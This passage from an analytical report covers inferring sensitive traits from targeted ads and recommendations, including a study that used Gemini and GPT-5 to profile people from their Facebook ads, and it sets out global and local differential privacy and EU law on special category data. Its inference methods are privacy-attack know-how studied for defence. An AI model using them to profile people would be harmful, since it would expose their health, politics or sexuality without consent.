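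The researchers' TikTok ad received 11,667 views, two comments and one like in December 2025. TikTok showed them the names and profile pictures of both commenters, but not of the person who liked the ad. On Meta's platforms, the ad reached about 13,800 Facebook accounts and 17,500 Instagram accounts in January 2026. The researchers could identify the people behind all four reactions on Facebook, and behind 10 of 11 comments and 8 of 14 reactions on Instagram. Some of these came from private accounts.

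Because the ads went to all adults, the names revealed nothing sensitive. But an advertiser who had targeted people by household income or their children's ages would have received the names of people who matched. The test shows that the channel exists but does not measure how much an advertiser could learn from it.

Li (2026) addresses that question with a simulation in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*. Li treats each campaign as a query to a noisy oracle, a source whose answers are unreliable. The advertiser chooses an audience and a topic, and the answer is the list of people who respond. The list is unreliable because a person may fit the audience and never see the ad, see it and ignore it, or respond without the platform disclosing their name.

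A simple attacker combines the answers with Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, S = 1 means that the person has the trait, and Yₜ is what the advertiser sees about them in campaign t, then after T campaigns

log odds(S = 1) = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σₜ log[ P(Yₜ | S = 1) / P(Yₜ | S = 0) ], summed from t = 1 to T.

Each campaign adds one term, so weak clues add up as they did with Likes. This again assumes that a person's responses are independent once the trait is known. Li therefore also trained ordinary classifiers, which do not need that assumption, and they performed no better.

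Each run of the simulation had 8,000 synthetic users, 160 campaigns and one hidden trait, an interest in health. Li ran it 28 times in each of two settings, one with a higher rate of interaction. In the main setting, the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.64 as campaigns accumulated. By the end, the advertiser had seen about one response per user. For 17% of users, it was at least 70% confident that they did or did not have the trait.

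Li then applied different disclosure rules to the results:

| What the advertiser receives | AUC, main setting | AUC, more interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The name of everyone who responds | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| Names for certain kinds of response only | 0.584 | 0.601 |
| A random selection of the names | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| Names only if enough people respond | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| Total responses only | 0.500 | 0.500 |

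Requiring a minimum number of responses had no measurable effect, because campaigns usually met the minimum. Showing only some kinds of response, as TikTok did by naming people who commented on an ad but not those who liked it, removed more than a third of the advantage over chance. Releasing names at random removed slightly less. Random release exposes fewer people, but every name released is still a true record, so the people named cannot plausibly deny having responded.

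Li's attack needs a record for each user, so it necessarily scores 0.500, or chance, when given only totals without names. That score doesn't measure what an attacker could infer from the totals themselves, which Li leaves to a separate model of the attacker. Korolova's first method used only totals, and it succeeded because the audience was a single person. Removing names prevents Li's attack, but a platform that does so still has to limit what the totals reveal, for example by adding noise to them.

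Korolova's method worked because it used narrow audiences, but narrowing the audience did not help Li's advertiser. Audiences defined by one condition gave an AUC of 0.63, while audiences defined by three gave 0.50, which is no better than chance, because too few people saw the ads and responded. Korolova sought information about one known person, whereas Li's advertiser is trying to sort thousands of people and needs many of them to respond.

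### What a weak simulated signal implies

Even an AUC as low as 0.64 can matter. The single click in the example of 10,000 people has the same AUC, and it made membership far more likely for those who clicked. An auditor should therefore also report how many people an observer could become confident about, as Li does.

Those confidence figures also depend on the base rate, the share of users who have the trait. Li's average precision was 0.64. Random guessing would score the base rate, so with such a modest AUC, the trait must have been common among the synthetic users. If half of them had it, reaching 70% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.3. For a trait that 4% of people have, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 9%.

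The simulation was also almost certain to find a signal, because Li's model makes the chance of a response depend on the trait. The size of the signal depends on the assumed response rates, which the one field test suggests are high. Li's simulated users produced a visible response in about 0.65% of campaigns. In the field test, on Facebook and Instagram, Kieserman and colleagues could identify the source of 22 responses from about 31,000 accounts, or 0.07%, which is about a ninth of Li's rate. However, their ad explained what responding would reveal, which may have put people off.

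On the other hand, real advertisers may know more than Li's advertiser, who has no customer lists, purchase records or data from brokers. The figure of 0.64 therefore shouldn't be applied to any real platform. The comparison of disclosure rules is more useful, because hiding some or all names gives this attacker less evidence whatever the response rates are. To estimate the risk on a particular platform, an auditor could measure how often consenting users with and without a trait respond to the same ads, and put those rates into the formula.

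### What the ads on a screen reveal

Onlookers cannot choose an audience and receive no report, so they have to reason backwards from the ads to the person.

Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran, in *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012), inferred people's interests from their Google ads, which anyone on the same network could read because they were sent unencrypted at the time. Forty volunteers supplied two days of browsing history. For each volunteer, the researchers visited 30 of the sites to build a profile, and Google's preferences page showed which interests Google had recorded, about 18 on average. The researchers then visited other sites with the same profile and collected the ads. They discarded ads that matched the page they appeared on and ads that everyone received, and took the topics of the remaining ads as the person's interests.

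In the most revealing test, the researchers simulated a person whose browsing at work was unrelated to their private interests. From the ads on 15 unrelated sites, they recovered 58% of the broad categories in the person's profile, such as "Travel", and 79% of the broad categories they inferred were correct. For exact categories, both figures fell to between 12% and 13%. An employer watching the office network could have learned an employee's general interests but few of their specific ones.

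Broad categories are also easier to guess because many people are interested in entertainment or travel. The researchers do not report how accurate an onlooker would be by guessing the most popular categories for everyone. Even so, some of the few exact matches could be sensitive. In one demonstration, the ads alone revealed that a profile included dating sites.

A mobile app's developer can also be an onlooker, because the app can observe the personalised ads shown inside it. Meng, Ding and colleagues studied this case in *The Price of Free* (2016). According to Georgia Tech, where they worked, a developer could infer a user's gender with 75% accuracy, parental status with 66% and age group with 54%. These figures, too, mean little without base rates.

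Chen and colleagues replaced the specialised methods with a general-purpose language model. Their 891 Australian volunteers had answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin, which recorded 435,314 Facebook ad impressions between 2021 and 2023. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first described each ad. It then guessed the person's traits from each browsing session, giving written reasons, and used the reasons from all sessions to make an overall guess. The researchers did not train it on any of the questionnaire answers.

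They compared its accuracy with two baselines: always guessing the most common group, and guessing at random in proportion to each group's size. Group sizes came from the Australian census and, for party preference, an election survey. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest group among the volunteers themselves, calculated from the make-up of the sample.

| Trait | Model | Most common group nationally | Random by national shares | Largest group in the sample |
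|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7 groups) | 41% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| Education (3 groups) | 45% | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment (3 groups) | 62% | 57% | 47% | 57% |
| Party (5 groups) | 40% | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Income (12 groups) | 9% | 9% | 8% | 16% |

The national baselines are easy to beat because the volunteers were not representative of the country. Only 3% of them preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, one of Australia's two main political blocs, so guessing "Coalition" for everybody was almost always wrong. Guessing "Labor" would have been right for 37%, close to the model's 40%. For education, the model's lead shrinks in the same way, from 23 percentage points to 3.

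The ads carried some information about both party and education. The model's F1 score, averaged over the groups so that small ones count as much as large ones, was 0.24 for party and 0.34 for education, compared with about 0.11 and 0.20 for always guessing the largest group. The model's clearest success was age, which it predicted correctly twice as often as either way of guessing the most common group, with an average error of less than one age bracket. It failed most clearly on income, although its wrong guesses tended to be closer to the right bracket than random ones.

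Chen and colleagues also gave 100 single sessions to six human judges and several models, including the more capable GPT-5:

| Trait | Human judges | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 76% |
| Age | 22% | 30% | 31% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 46% |
| Employment | 38% | 51% | 51% |
| Party | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Income | 9% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5 and the human judges did about equally well on gender, since a difference of a few points could be chance with only 100 sessions. Both models did better than people on education and employment. However, the judges looked at images of the ads while the models read structured descriptions, so the comparison is not exact. On political party, people and models all scored below the roughly 37% that always guessing "Labor" would have scored if the sessions mirrored the whole sample, as the researchers intended.

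One session of ads is weak evidence for most traits, but a longer record is stronger. For gender, Gemini's accuracy rose from 59% across single sessions to 75% with a person's full history. Chen and colleagues estimate that the model was also 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than human judges, which makes it practical to profile everyone who installs a browser extension.

The participants were volunteers who used Facebook on a desktop computer, so the results may not hold for phones or other platforms. Chen and colleagues did not test religion, health or sexual orientation, and the results for age and gender cannot be assumed to apply to those attributes.

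### Other personalised outputs

How much a list of recommendations reveals depends on what else the attacker knows. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* reports 76% accuracy in inferring gender from film recommendations, for an attacker who also has other users' viewing histories and builds a copy of the recommender. An outside observer with only the lists and the genders of some other users to learn from reached 71%, which is no better than answering "man" for everyone in the full dataset. The outside observer reached 57% on both a music dataset and one that mixed news, videos and ads, while the best-informed attacker reached 65% and 68% respectively.

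The same work shows that testing a defence against only the weakest attacker can overstate how well it protects people. Against a recommender designed to keep traits out of its embeddings, the accuracy of the weakest attacker, the outside observer, fell from 71% to 57% for gender, but the best-informed attacker's fell only from 76% to 74%. Replacing some recommended items with others from the same category lowered the accuracy for gender by less than half a percentage point.

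What an onlooker learns from any such output, whether an ad, a film or a news story, follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(output | trait) / P(output | no trait).

An ad reveals nothing about a trait only if the system shows it equally often to people with and without the trait. If the two groups click differently, a system that learns from clicks to choose ads will usually show the ad to one group more often. An onlooker who sees which ad a person gets can then infer something about the trait, even if nobody ever recorded it and the onlooker never sees a click.

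In the second round of the example, only the people who clicked the first ad see it again, so the ratio is 15 and the onlooker's probability is again 38%. If the platform also shows that ad to a random 5% of the other 9,688 people, most of the people who see it have been chosen at random, and the probability falls to 17%. The platform loses about 11 clicks, because the randomly chosen people would have been more likely to click the second ad.

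## Defining the protection: global and local differential privacy

An advertiser who knows how everyone else in an audience behaved can work out what the last person did, even if the audience meets a minimum size. Differential privacy limits what the advertiser can learn about that person, however much it knows about the others, by making the information it receives partly random.

### A survey method from 1965

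The idea goes back to 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed that people answer surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour partly at random, a method called randomized response. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which each person gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the opposite answer with probability 1/3.

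A person whose true answer is yes will say "yes" twice as often as a person whose true answer is no. Hearing "yes" therefore doubles the odds that the true answer is yes, and nobody can get more than that out of the reply. The interviewer can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If the true answer is yes for a share *s* of people, the expected share who say "yes" is

(2/3)s + (1/3)(1 − s) = 1/3 + s/3,

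so if 40% of a large sample say "yes", *s* is about 20%.

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith turned this kind of limit into a definition that applies to any computation on personal data. They called it indistinguishability, and a colleague later suggested the name "differential privacy". The journal version of their paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), gives the definition in its present form.

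### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. In the example of 10,000 people, each person has one row in the dataset, which contains 1 if they clicked the ad and 0 if they did not. Changing one person's row from 1 to 0 produces a neighbour.

Let M be a mechanism, meaning a procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output partly by chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

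Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a non-negative number the designer chooses. Because D and D′ can swap places, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1, changing one person's data can make an output at most 2.72 times as likely. Warner's method with a 2/3 chance of a true answer has a ratio of 2, so its ε is ln 2, or about 0.69.

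An exact count fails the test for every ε. If 312 people clicked, the output "312" has probability 1 with the true dataset and probability 0 with a neighbour in which one of them did not click, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. The same argument rules out any procedure without randomness, unless its output is the same for every dataset.

Randomness alone is not enough either. Dwork and colleagues consider a mechanism that publishes each person's true record with a small probability. It protects most people but fully exposes a few. It fails the definition because a published record could not have appeared if that person had not been in the data. Li's rule, which gives advertisers the names of a random selection of people who responded, fails for the same reason.

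Researchers define neighbours in different ways. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that some add or remove one person's record, some replace it with a different one, and others set it to a default value such as zero. Replacing a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε = 1 under the add-or-remove rule can be as weak as ε = 2 under replacement. The choice makes no difference for a total of clicks, because a person who does not click and a person who is absent both add zero. But it matters for a report that counts clickers and non-clickers separately, because replacing one person's record can change both counts. Comparing two products therefore requires knowing which rule each one uses. The calculations for the 10,000 people use replacement.

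### What epsilon limits

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a person belongs to the sensitive group. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the output's probability for a member to its probability for a non-member. If the output is ε-differentially private, that ratio is between e^−ε and e^ε, because changing the person's row changes the output's probability by at most a factor of e^ε. A base rate of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. At ε = 1, one output can raise the odds to at most 1 to 8.8, a probability of 10.2%, or lower the probability to no less than 1.5%.

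| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible estimate, starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 10.2% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 23.5% |
| 5 | 148 | 86% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) came out in March 2025. The draft also notes that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end of this range did not always find meaningful privacy. As the table shows, the guarantee at ε = 5 would allow an observer to become 86% sure of a trait that 4% of people have, although a particular system may leak much less than its ε allows.

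Epsilon also limits how well anyone can sort people by a trait. Dwork and colleagues cite a result by Wasserman and Zhou, that for any test based on the output,

share of members correctly flagged ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged.

At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. With the stricter cut-off, the model trained on Facebook Likes correctly flagged about a quarter of gay men at the same 1% error rate.

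Both limits depend on the assumption that the trait affects the output only through the person's own data. If the observer believes that friends tend to share the trait, the friends' clicks are evidence too, and ε for one person does not limit what those clicks reveal. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that any limit on how far beliefs shift requires assumptions about what the observer believed beforehand. Whatever those beliefs were, the observer will reach almost the same conclusions from the output as they would have without this person's data.

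That comparison also shows which inferences differential privacy permits. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an observer knows that Alice smokes, and a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease. The observer concludes that Alice is at high risk, but would have concluded the same if she had not taken part. Similarly, differentially private statistics may reveal that members of the sensitive group click an ad 30% of the time and others 2%. Anyone who learns from another source that a particular person clicked can still infer a 38% chance that the person belongs to the group.

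Many products' privacy guarantees include a second number, δ (delta), which adds a small allowance to the right-hand side of the definition. Near and Darais warn that this allowance can permit a complete failure of privacy for rare events. If the data covers *n* people, a mechanism that publishes everything about one person chosen at random can satisfy this weaker definition when δ is larger than 1/*n*. For 10,000 people, δ therefore has to be far below 0.0001.

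### Global and local

The definition does not specify who runs the mechanism. In global differential privacy, often called central, a trusted party collects everyone's true data and adds noise to what it releases. In local differential privacy, each person's device applies a randomizer R to that person's data and sends out only the result.

Global: for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data,
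Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Local: for all values v and v′ that one person's data could take,
Pr[R(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(v′) ∈ S].

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | In what the platform releases | In each person's report, before it leaves the device |
| What the definition compares | Two whole datasets that differ in one person | Any two values of one person's data |
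| Who cannot learn much about the person | Those who see only the releases | Everyone who sees only the reports, including the platform |
| Whom people must trust | The platform | Their own device and its software |

If every report satisfies the local definition, the full collection of reports satisfies the global one with the same ε, because changing one person's data affects only that person's report. The reverse does not hold, because a platform can publish a total that satisfies the global definition while still storing every true click.

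Local protection is the older practice, because Warner's respondents already randomized their own answers. According to Dwork and colleagues, the limit on worst-case changes in belief that Evfimievski and co-workers proposed in 2003 is a special case of the later definition of differential privacy, for data that people randomize before handing them over. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues compared the two models and described the local one as differential privacy applied to each person's randomizer. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, by Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), examines how accurately anyone can estimate averages and other quantities when data stay private "even from the statistician". Their *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (2013) shows that Warner's method is an optimal way to run a survey under local privacy. Gajane and colleagues credit these three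 researchers with extending differential privacy to the local setting, but the work by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues came five years earlier.

Near and Darais compare the models by whom people must trust. They distinguish the data subjects (in advertising, the people who see the ads), the curator who gathers the data (the platform), and the consumers who receive the results (the advertisers). The central model treats the curator as trusted, which includes assuming that nobody will hack its servers. If that assumption is false, the guarantee is meaningless. The local model treats the curator as untrusted, so a hacker who breaks into the server finds only noisy reports. OpenDP's *The Local Model* adds that the noise also protects people if someone intercepts a report on its way to the server. Near and Darais's draft also lists two intermediate designs, the shuffle model and secure computation,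 which do not require a trusted curator but depend on further security assumptions.

A company that promises "differential privacy" without saying whether it is local or global doesn't tell people who can see their true data. *Models Matter* finds that existing explanations fail to give people accurate expectations, because those expectations depend on which of the two models the company uses. Software vendors can also mislead their customers. NIST gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST presents its guidelines as a way to assess such claims.

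### Several releases about the same person

A platform rarely learns or publishes just one thing about a person. If it makes one release with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the probability ratios multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The two releases together therefore have an ε of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Dwork and colleagues prove that this rule, called composition, also holds when someone chooses each new question based on earlier answers. Advertising requires this stronger form because the platform picks each new ad after seeing the response to the last one.

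Composition lets a designer treat ε as a budget. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 use up a total budget of 1, after which the platform has to stop answering questions about the same data. The rule also applies across organisations. If two ad networks hold data about the same person and each makes a release with ε = 1, the combined guarantee against an observer who sees both is only ε = 2. In the running example, that raises the observer's highest possible estimate from 10.2% to 23.5%, even if neither network knows about the other.

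Repetition can also defeat local privacy. Suppose a device randomizes the same click ten times at ε = 1 and sends all ten answers. On average, about seven will be true. If seven of the ten reports say "click", the odds that the person really clicked rise by a factor of e^(7−3), or about 55, and the probability of membership in the sensitive group rises from 4% to about 26%. With enough repetitions, averaging removes the noise and the platform gets back to 38%.

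The device can avoid this by randomizing the click once and sending the same answer each time. Repeating the answer uses no extra privacy budget because of a property called post-processing, which means that anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the true data, has the same guarantee. A platform that holds only noisy reports can train any model on them, combine them with purchased data, or sell them without revealing more than their ε allows. If the platform holds the true clicks, it can compute anything from them for itself, and each new release it makes from them uses up more of the budget.

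### One click, one day or one person

A value of ε means little until the designer specifies what it protects. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy and consider it in many ways more important than ε. Neighbouring datasets differ in one event, such as a click, under event-level privacy, and in everything one person contributed under user-level privacy.

Suppose someone sees three ads a day for 30 days and sends a report on each. If ε = 1 covers each report separately, composition gives a limit of ε = 90 for the month, which provides no practical protection. If it covers all of the person's reports from one day, the limit for the month is 30. If it covers all of the person's reports, the limit stays at 1 however many ads they see.

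Near and Darais point out that event-level privacy for website logs protects a single visit but not repeated visits, and that a daily limit does not protect activities that recur every day. Advertising data have the same weakness, because one click on an ad for a clinic might be an accident, but weekly clicks suggest that the person is a patient. The draft recommends user-level privacy as the default. One way to achieve it is to keep only a fixed number of reports from each person and add enough noise to cover all of them.

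Even a formal definition can obscure whether ε applies to one click or to all of a person's clicks. Gajane and colleagues state their local guarantee for whole sequences of feedback, but their condition for randomized response compares only the two possible values of one click. If a device randomizes each click independently, two sequences that differ in *k* clicks can produce the same output with probabilities that differ by a factor of e^(kε). Their ε therefore applies to one click, and a person who sends *k* reports has a guarantee of only kε.

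### Both definitions at epsilon 1

The 10,000 people in the example each see one ad once, so protecting a click is equivalent to protecting a person. Without protection, a click raises the probability of membership from 4% to 38%.

Under global privacy, the platform still receives all 312 true clicks, knows who made them, and can estimate a 38% probability for each of those people. It adds noise only when it reports the total to the advertiser. With the type of noise that Dwork and colleagues use for counts, the reported total would be within 3 of the true figure about 95% of the time.

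If an advertiser already knows what the other 9,999 people did, the noisy total can raise its estimate of the probability that the last person clicked from about 3% to at most 8%. Because a click is only partial evidence that someone belongs to the group, the advertiser's estimate of the probability that this person belongs to it cannot rise above about 5.8%.

Under local privacy, each device randomizes the click before the platform receives it. Gajane and colleagues give the best probability of reporting the truth as e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is about 0.731 at ε = 1. The device reports the opposite with probability 0.269. A member's device then reports a click with probability

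0.30 × 0.731 + 0.70 × 0.269 ≈ 0.408,

and a non-member's device with probability

0.02 × 0.731 + 0.98 × 0.269 ≈ 0.278.

Bayes' rule gives

P(member | reported click) = (0.04 × 0.408) / (0.04 × 0.408 + 0.96 × 0.278) ≈ 0.058.

A reported click therefore raises the platform's estimate from 4% to only 5.8%, and a report of no click lowers it to about 3.3%. About 2,834 devices report a click, but only 228 of those reports come from people who clicked, so a person whose device reports a click can credibly deny having made one.

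At ε = 1, no single report can raise the estimate above the general limit of 10.2%, whatever the ad or the groups' tastes. The estimate would reach that limit only if every member of the group clicked and nobody else did. A larger ε would give much less protection. At ε = 5, one reported click would raise the estimate to about 32%, close to the 38% that the platform gets from a true click.

The advertiser under global privacy and the platform under local privacy both reach at most 5.8% here, because ε and the click rates are the same. The models differ in which observers face that limit. Neither model covers information that reaches an observer by another route. If the link in an ad passes through the platform's own server, the platform sees the true click despite the randomized report. The platform can also infer the trait from the person's browsing history or other context, unless the device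 randomizes that too. If the person clicks through and orders from the advertiser's website, the advertiser learns of the click directly.

How much an onlooker can learn depends on how the platform chooses the next ad. If the platform adds noise only to the advertiser's total, it can still show the first ad again to exactly the 312 people who clicked. Anyone who sees the ad on a person's screen can then infer a 38% probability that the person has the sensitive attribute. If the platform has only randomized reports and shows the ad again to everyone reported as having clicked, the onlooker's inference is also limited to 5.8%, because post-processing the reports cannot weaken their privacy protection.

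The table gives the highest estimate of membership that each observer can reach in the example, starting from 4%.

| Observer | Global: ε = 1 for the reported total | Local: ε = 1 for each click report |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 38%, no protection | 5.8% |
| Hacker who steals the platform's click records | 38%, no protection | 5.8% |
| Advertiser who sees only the total | 5.8%, even if it knows everyone else's clicks | 5.8%, even if it knows everyone else's clicks |
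| Onlooker who sees the first ad shown again | 38%, unless the platform also protects its choice of ads | 5.8% |
| Advertiser who recognises the person on its own website after a click | 38%, no protection | 38%, no protection |

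## Deciding whether the platform can be trusted with raw clicks

A designer must decide whether to trust the platform with raw clicks before choosing between global and local differential privacy, because only local privacy keeps those clicks from the platform.

### The case for trust

The strongest practical argument for trusting the platform with raw clicks is accuracy. In the example of 10,000 people, noise at ε = 1 usually changes a total computed from true clicks by no more than 3. With randomized reports at the same ε, the platform can estimate the total only to within about 190, so it could easily confuse an ad that earned 312 clicks with one that earned 200. Some of the business also depends on individual clicks, because advertisers who pay per click want proof that each click happened, and a platform needs to see who clicked what to detect robots clicking on ads.

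Raw clicks are also easier to supervise when one company holds them. Many phone apps send personal data to thousands of advertising partners, according to *Privacy win* (2026) by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings legal complaints. A platform that keeps clicks on its own servers and releases only noisy totals would be a clear improvement. Regulators would know whom to investigate, and users would know where to ask to see or delete their data. The platform could restrict which employees see raw records, log every access, and delete each click after counting it.

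Local privacy also requires trusting whoever writes the software that adds the noise, which is often the platform. A company willing to lie about what it does on its servers could also ship an app that secretly sends the true clicks. But outsiders can examine an app and the data it sends, while they usually cannot see what a company does with true clicks on its servers.

### The case against

Gajane and colleagues argue that people need protection from the platform itself, because it receives the kind of feedback researchers have used to predict sensitive traits. They choose local privacy because global privacy protects people only from advertisers.

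The cited studies show that sensitive attributes can be predicted, but not that platforms predict them. Kosinski and colleagues worked with volunteers, and Korolova acted as an advertiser. Facebook's sensitive interest labels are better evidence because the platform made those inferences itself.

Platforms also have a commercial reason to infer traits, because traits help predict clicks and better predictions earn more money. In the running example, an algorithm that only maximised clicks sorted people partly by a sensitive trait. A platform that promises not to make such inferences would have to keep checking its own system, and would lose revenue by correcting it.

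Even a platform that keeps its promises can lose control of the data. In 2022, police in Nebraska obtained a warrant, and Meta gave them private messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about ending a pregnancy. A similar order could cover ad clicks. Global differential privacy does not protect the raw clicks a platform holds from a court order or a hacker.

Data can also leak through a partner. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that most of them had never installed. Meta faces a $25 billion penalty over this, the largest in its history, and plans to appeal, according to taz's *Cambridge-Analytica-Skandal* (2026). The penalty may deter other companies, but it comes more than a decade after the data left Facebook.

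The company that collects the clicks may not be the one that holds them later. Norway's data protection authority investigated how, between July 2018 and April 2020, the advertising company AppNexus handled data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. AT&T bought AppNexus in August 2018 and later renamed it Xandr, and Microsoft bought it in 2022. According to *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026), the authority also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its use of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation. This weakens the argument that a single holder is easier to supervise, because a regulator depends on the records the company keeps.

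### When the law protects an inferred trait

If the law effectively stopped platforms from inferring traits, there would be less need to keep clicks from them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its strictest protection to special category data, a closed list set out in Article 9. The list covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, some biometric data, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

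Companies may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Most of these were meant for bodies such as hospitals and employers, and *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that explicit consent is the only realistic one for advertising. Breaking the rule can cost a company €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The rule does not cover age, gender or income, although age and gender are among the traits that models predict best.

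The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly in three rulings:

- **C-184/20 (2022).** A Lithuanian law required some officials to publish their spouse's or partner's name, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The court held that data fall under Article 9 if they disclose a protected trait indirectly.
- **C-252/21 (2023).** Meta had linked people's visits to other websites and apps to their Facebook accounts. The court held that if such data reveal a protected trait, Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.
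- **C-446/21 (2024).** The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation to personalise ads. It also ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

Under these rulings, a platform cannot defend itself by saying that it only guessed a trait or guessed wrong. But the rulings do not set a threshold for how strong a clue must be before it "reveals" a trait. In the running example, one click raises the probability of membership in the sensitive group from 4% to 38%, and a single Like of a popular page might raise it to 6%. Almost all click data would be special category data if every correlation counted, but if only near-certainty counted, a platform could combine hundreds of weak clues without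 any one of them falling under Article 9. A platform that stores the label "interested in Islam" is clearly at risk, but the law is much less clear about an embedding that only makes religion easier to predict.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for ads on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 26(3) forbids these platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special category data, even if the person consents. The ban does not apply to small companies, or to a company like Xandr that passes ads between other firms' sites and apps. It also restricts only which ads a platform shows, so a platform can comply and still hold clicks that reveal a sensitive trait.

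Outsiders have trouble telling whether platforms comply. DG CNECT's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published by the European Commission's digital policy department, concludes that the Act has not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent their ad systems from harming users.

### Proposed changes to the EU rules

The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to noyb, the GDPR could under this proposal stop covering the tracking IDs that advertisers use to recognise phones and browsers. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member governments had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments want to keep the current definition of personal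 data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that the governments' position would create "massive loopholes for AI". It describes the change as passed, but the governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing GDPR applies until the two agree. Any change to the list in Article 9 would also affect the Digital Services Act's ban, which relies on the same list.

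### Two decisions from 2026

In September 2026, Berlin's data protection authority found that four German parties (the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left) had broken the GDPR with Facebook ads in the 2021 election. The parties had targeted people by their presumed political opinions without explicit consent, according to the authority's spokesperson, quoted by Rochel (2026) in *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig*. The authority also criticised the parties and Meta for not telling users enough about how they used the data.

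The decision matters for attribute inference because it concerned presumed opinions and the authority held the advertisers responsible for using the platform's profiles. The evidence came from viewers of a television programme who had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw.

The authority imposed no fine or ban, and its decisions are not yet final. Rijo (2026) notes in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* that noyb, which brought the complaints, published only the first page of each letter, so the authority's full reasoning is unknown. noyb (2026) complained that the authority took more than three years, during which Germany held another federal election. A fifth party, the AfD, is still fighting in court against the authority's demand for information.

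Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has prohibited profiling people with special category data to target political ads. Google and Meta no longer accept political ads, but *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the algorithms that choose ordinary posts now matter more in campaigns. The Digital Services Act's advertising ban does not cover those posts, even when a platform uses the same clicks to choose them.

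Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) on 2 October 2026 for processing Grindr users' advertising IDs and IP addresses together with the fact that they used Grindr. The authority ruled that a person's use of the app is itself information about their sexual orientation, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). Xandr had relied on Grindr to obtain consent, and that consent was invalid. The authority held that each company responsible for the data must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own use.

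The authority received the complaint in January 2020, so the decision took almost seven years, and Xandr can still appeal. Rijo also reports that the authority capped the possible fine at €20 million, using Xandr's own turnover instead of Microsoft's.

Neither case settles how the law treats data that only weakly suggests a sensitive trait. Using Grindr comes close to stating one's sexual orientation, and the Berlin case concerned ads deliberately targeted at political interests. Regulators have not yet shown how they would treat an algorithm that sorts people by such a trait without an explicit label for it.

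### Systems that combine clicks with conversations

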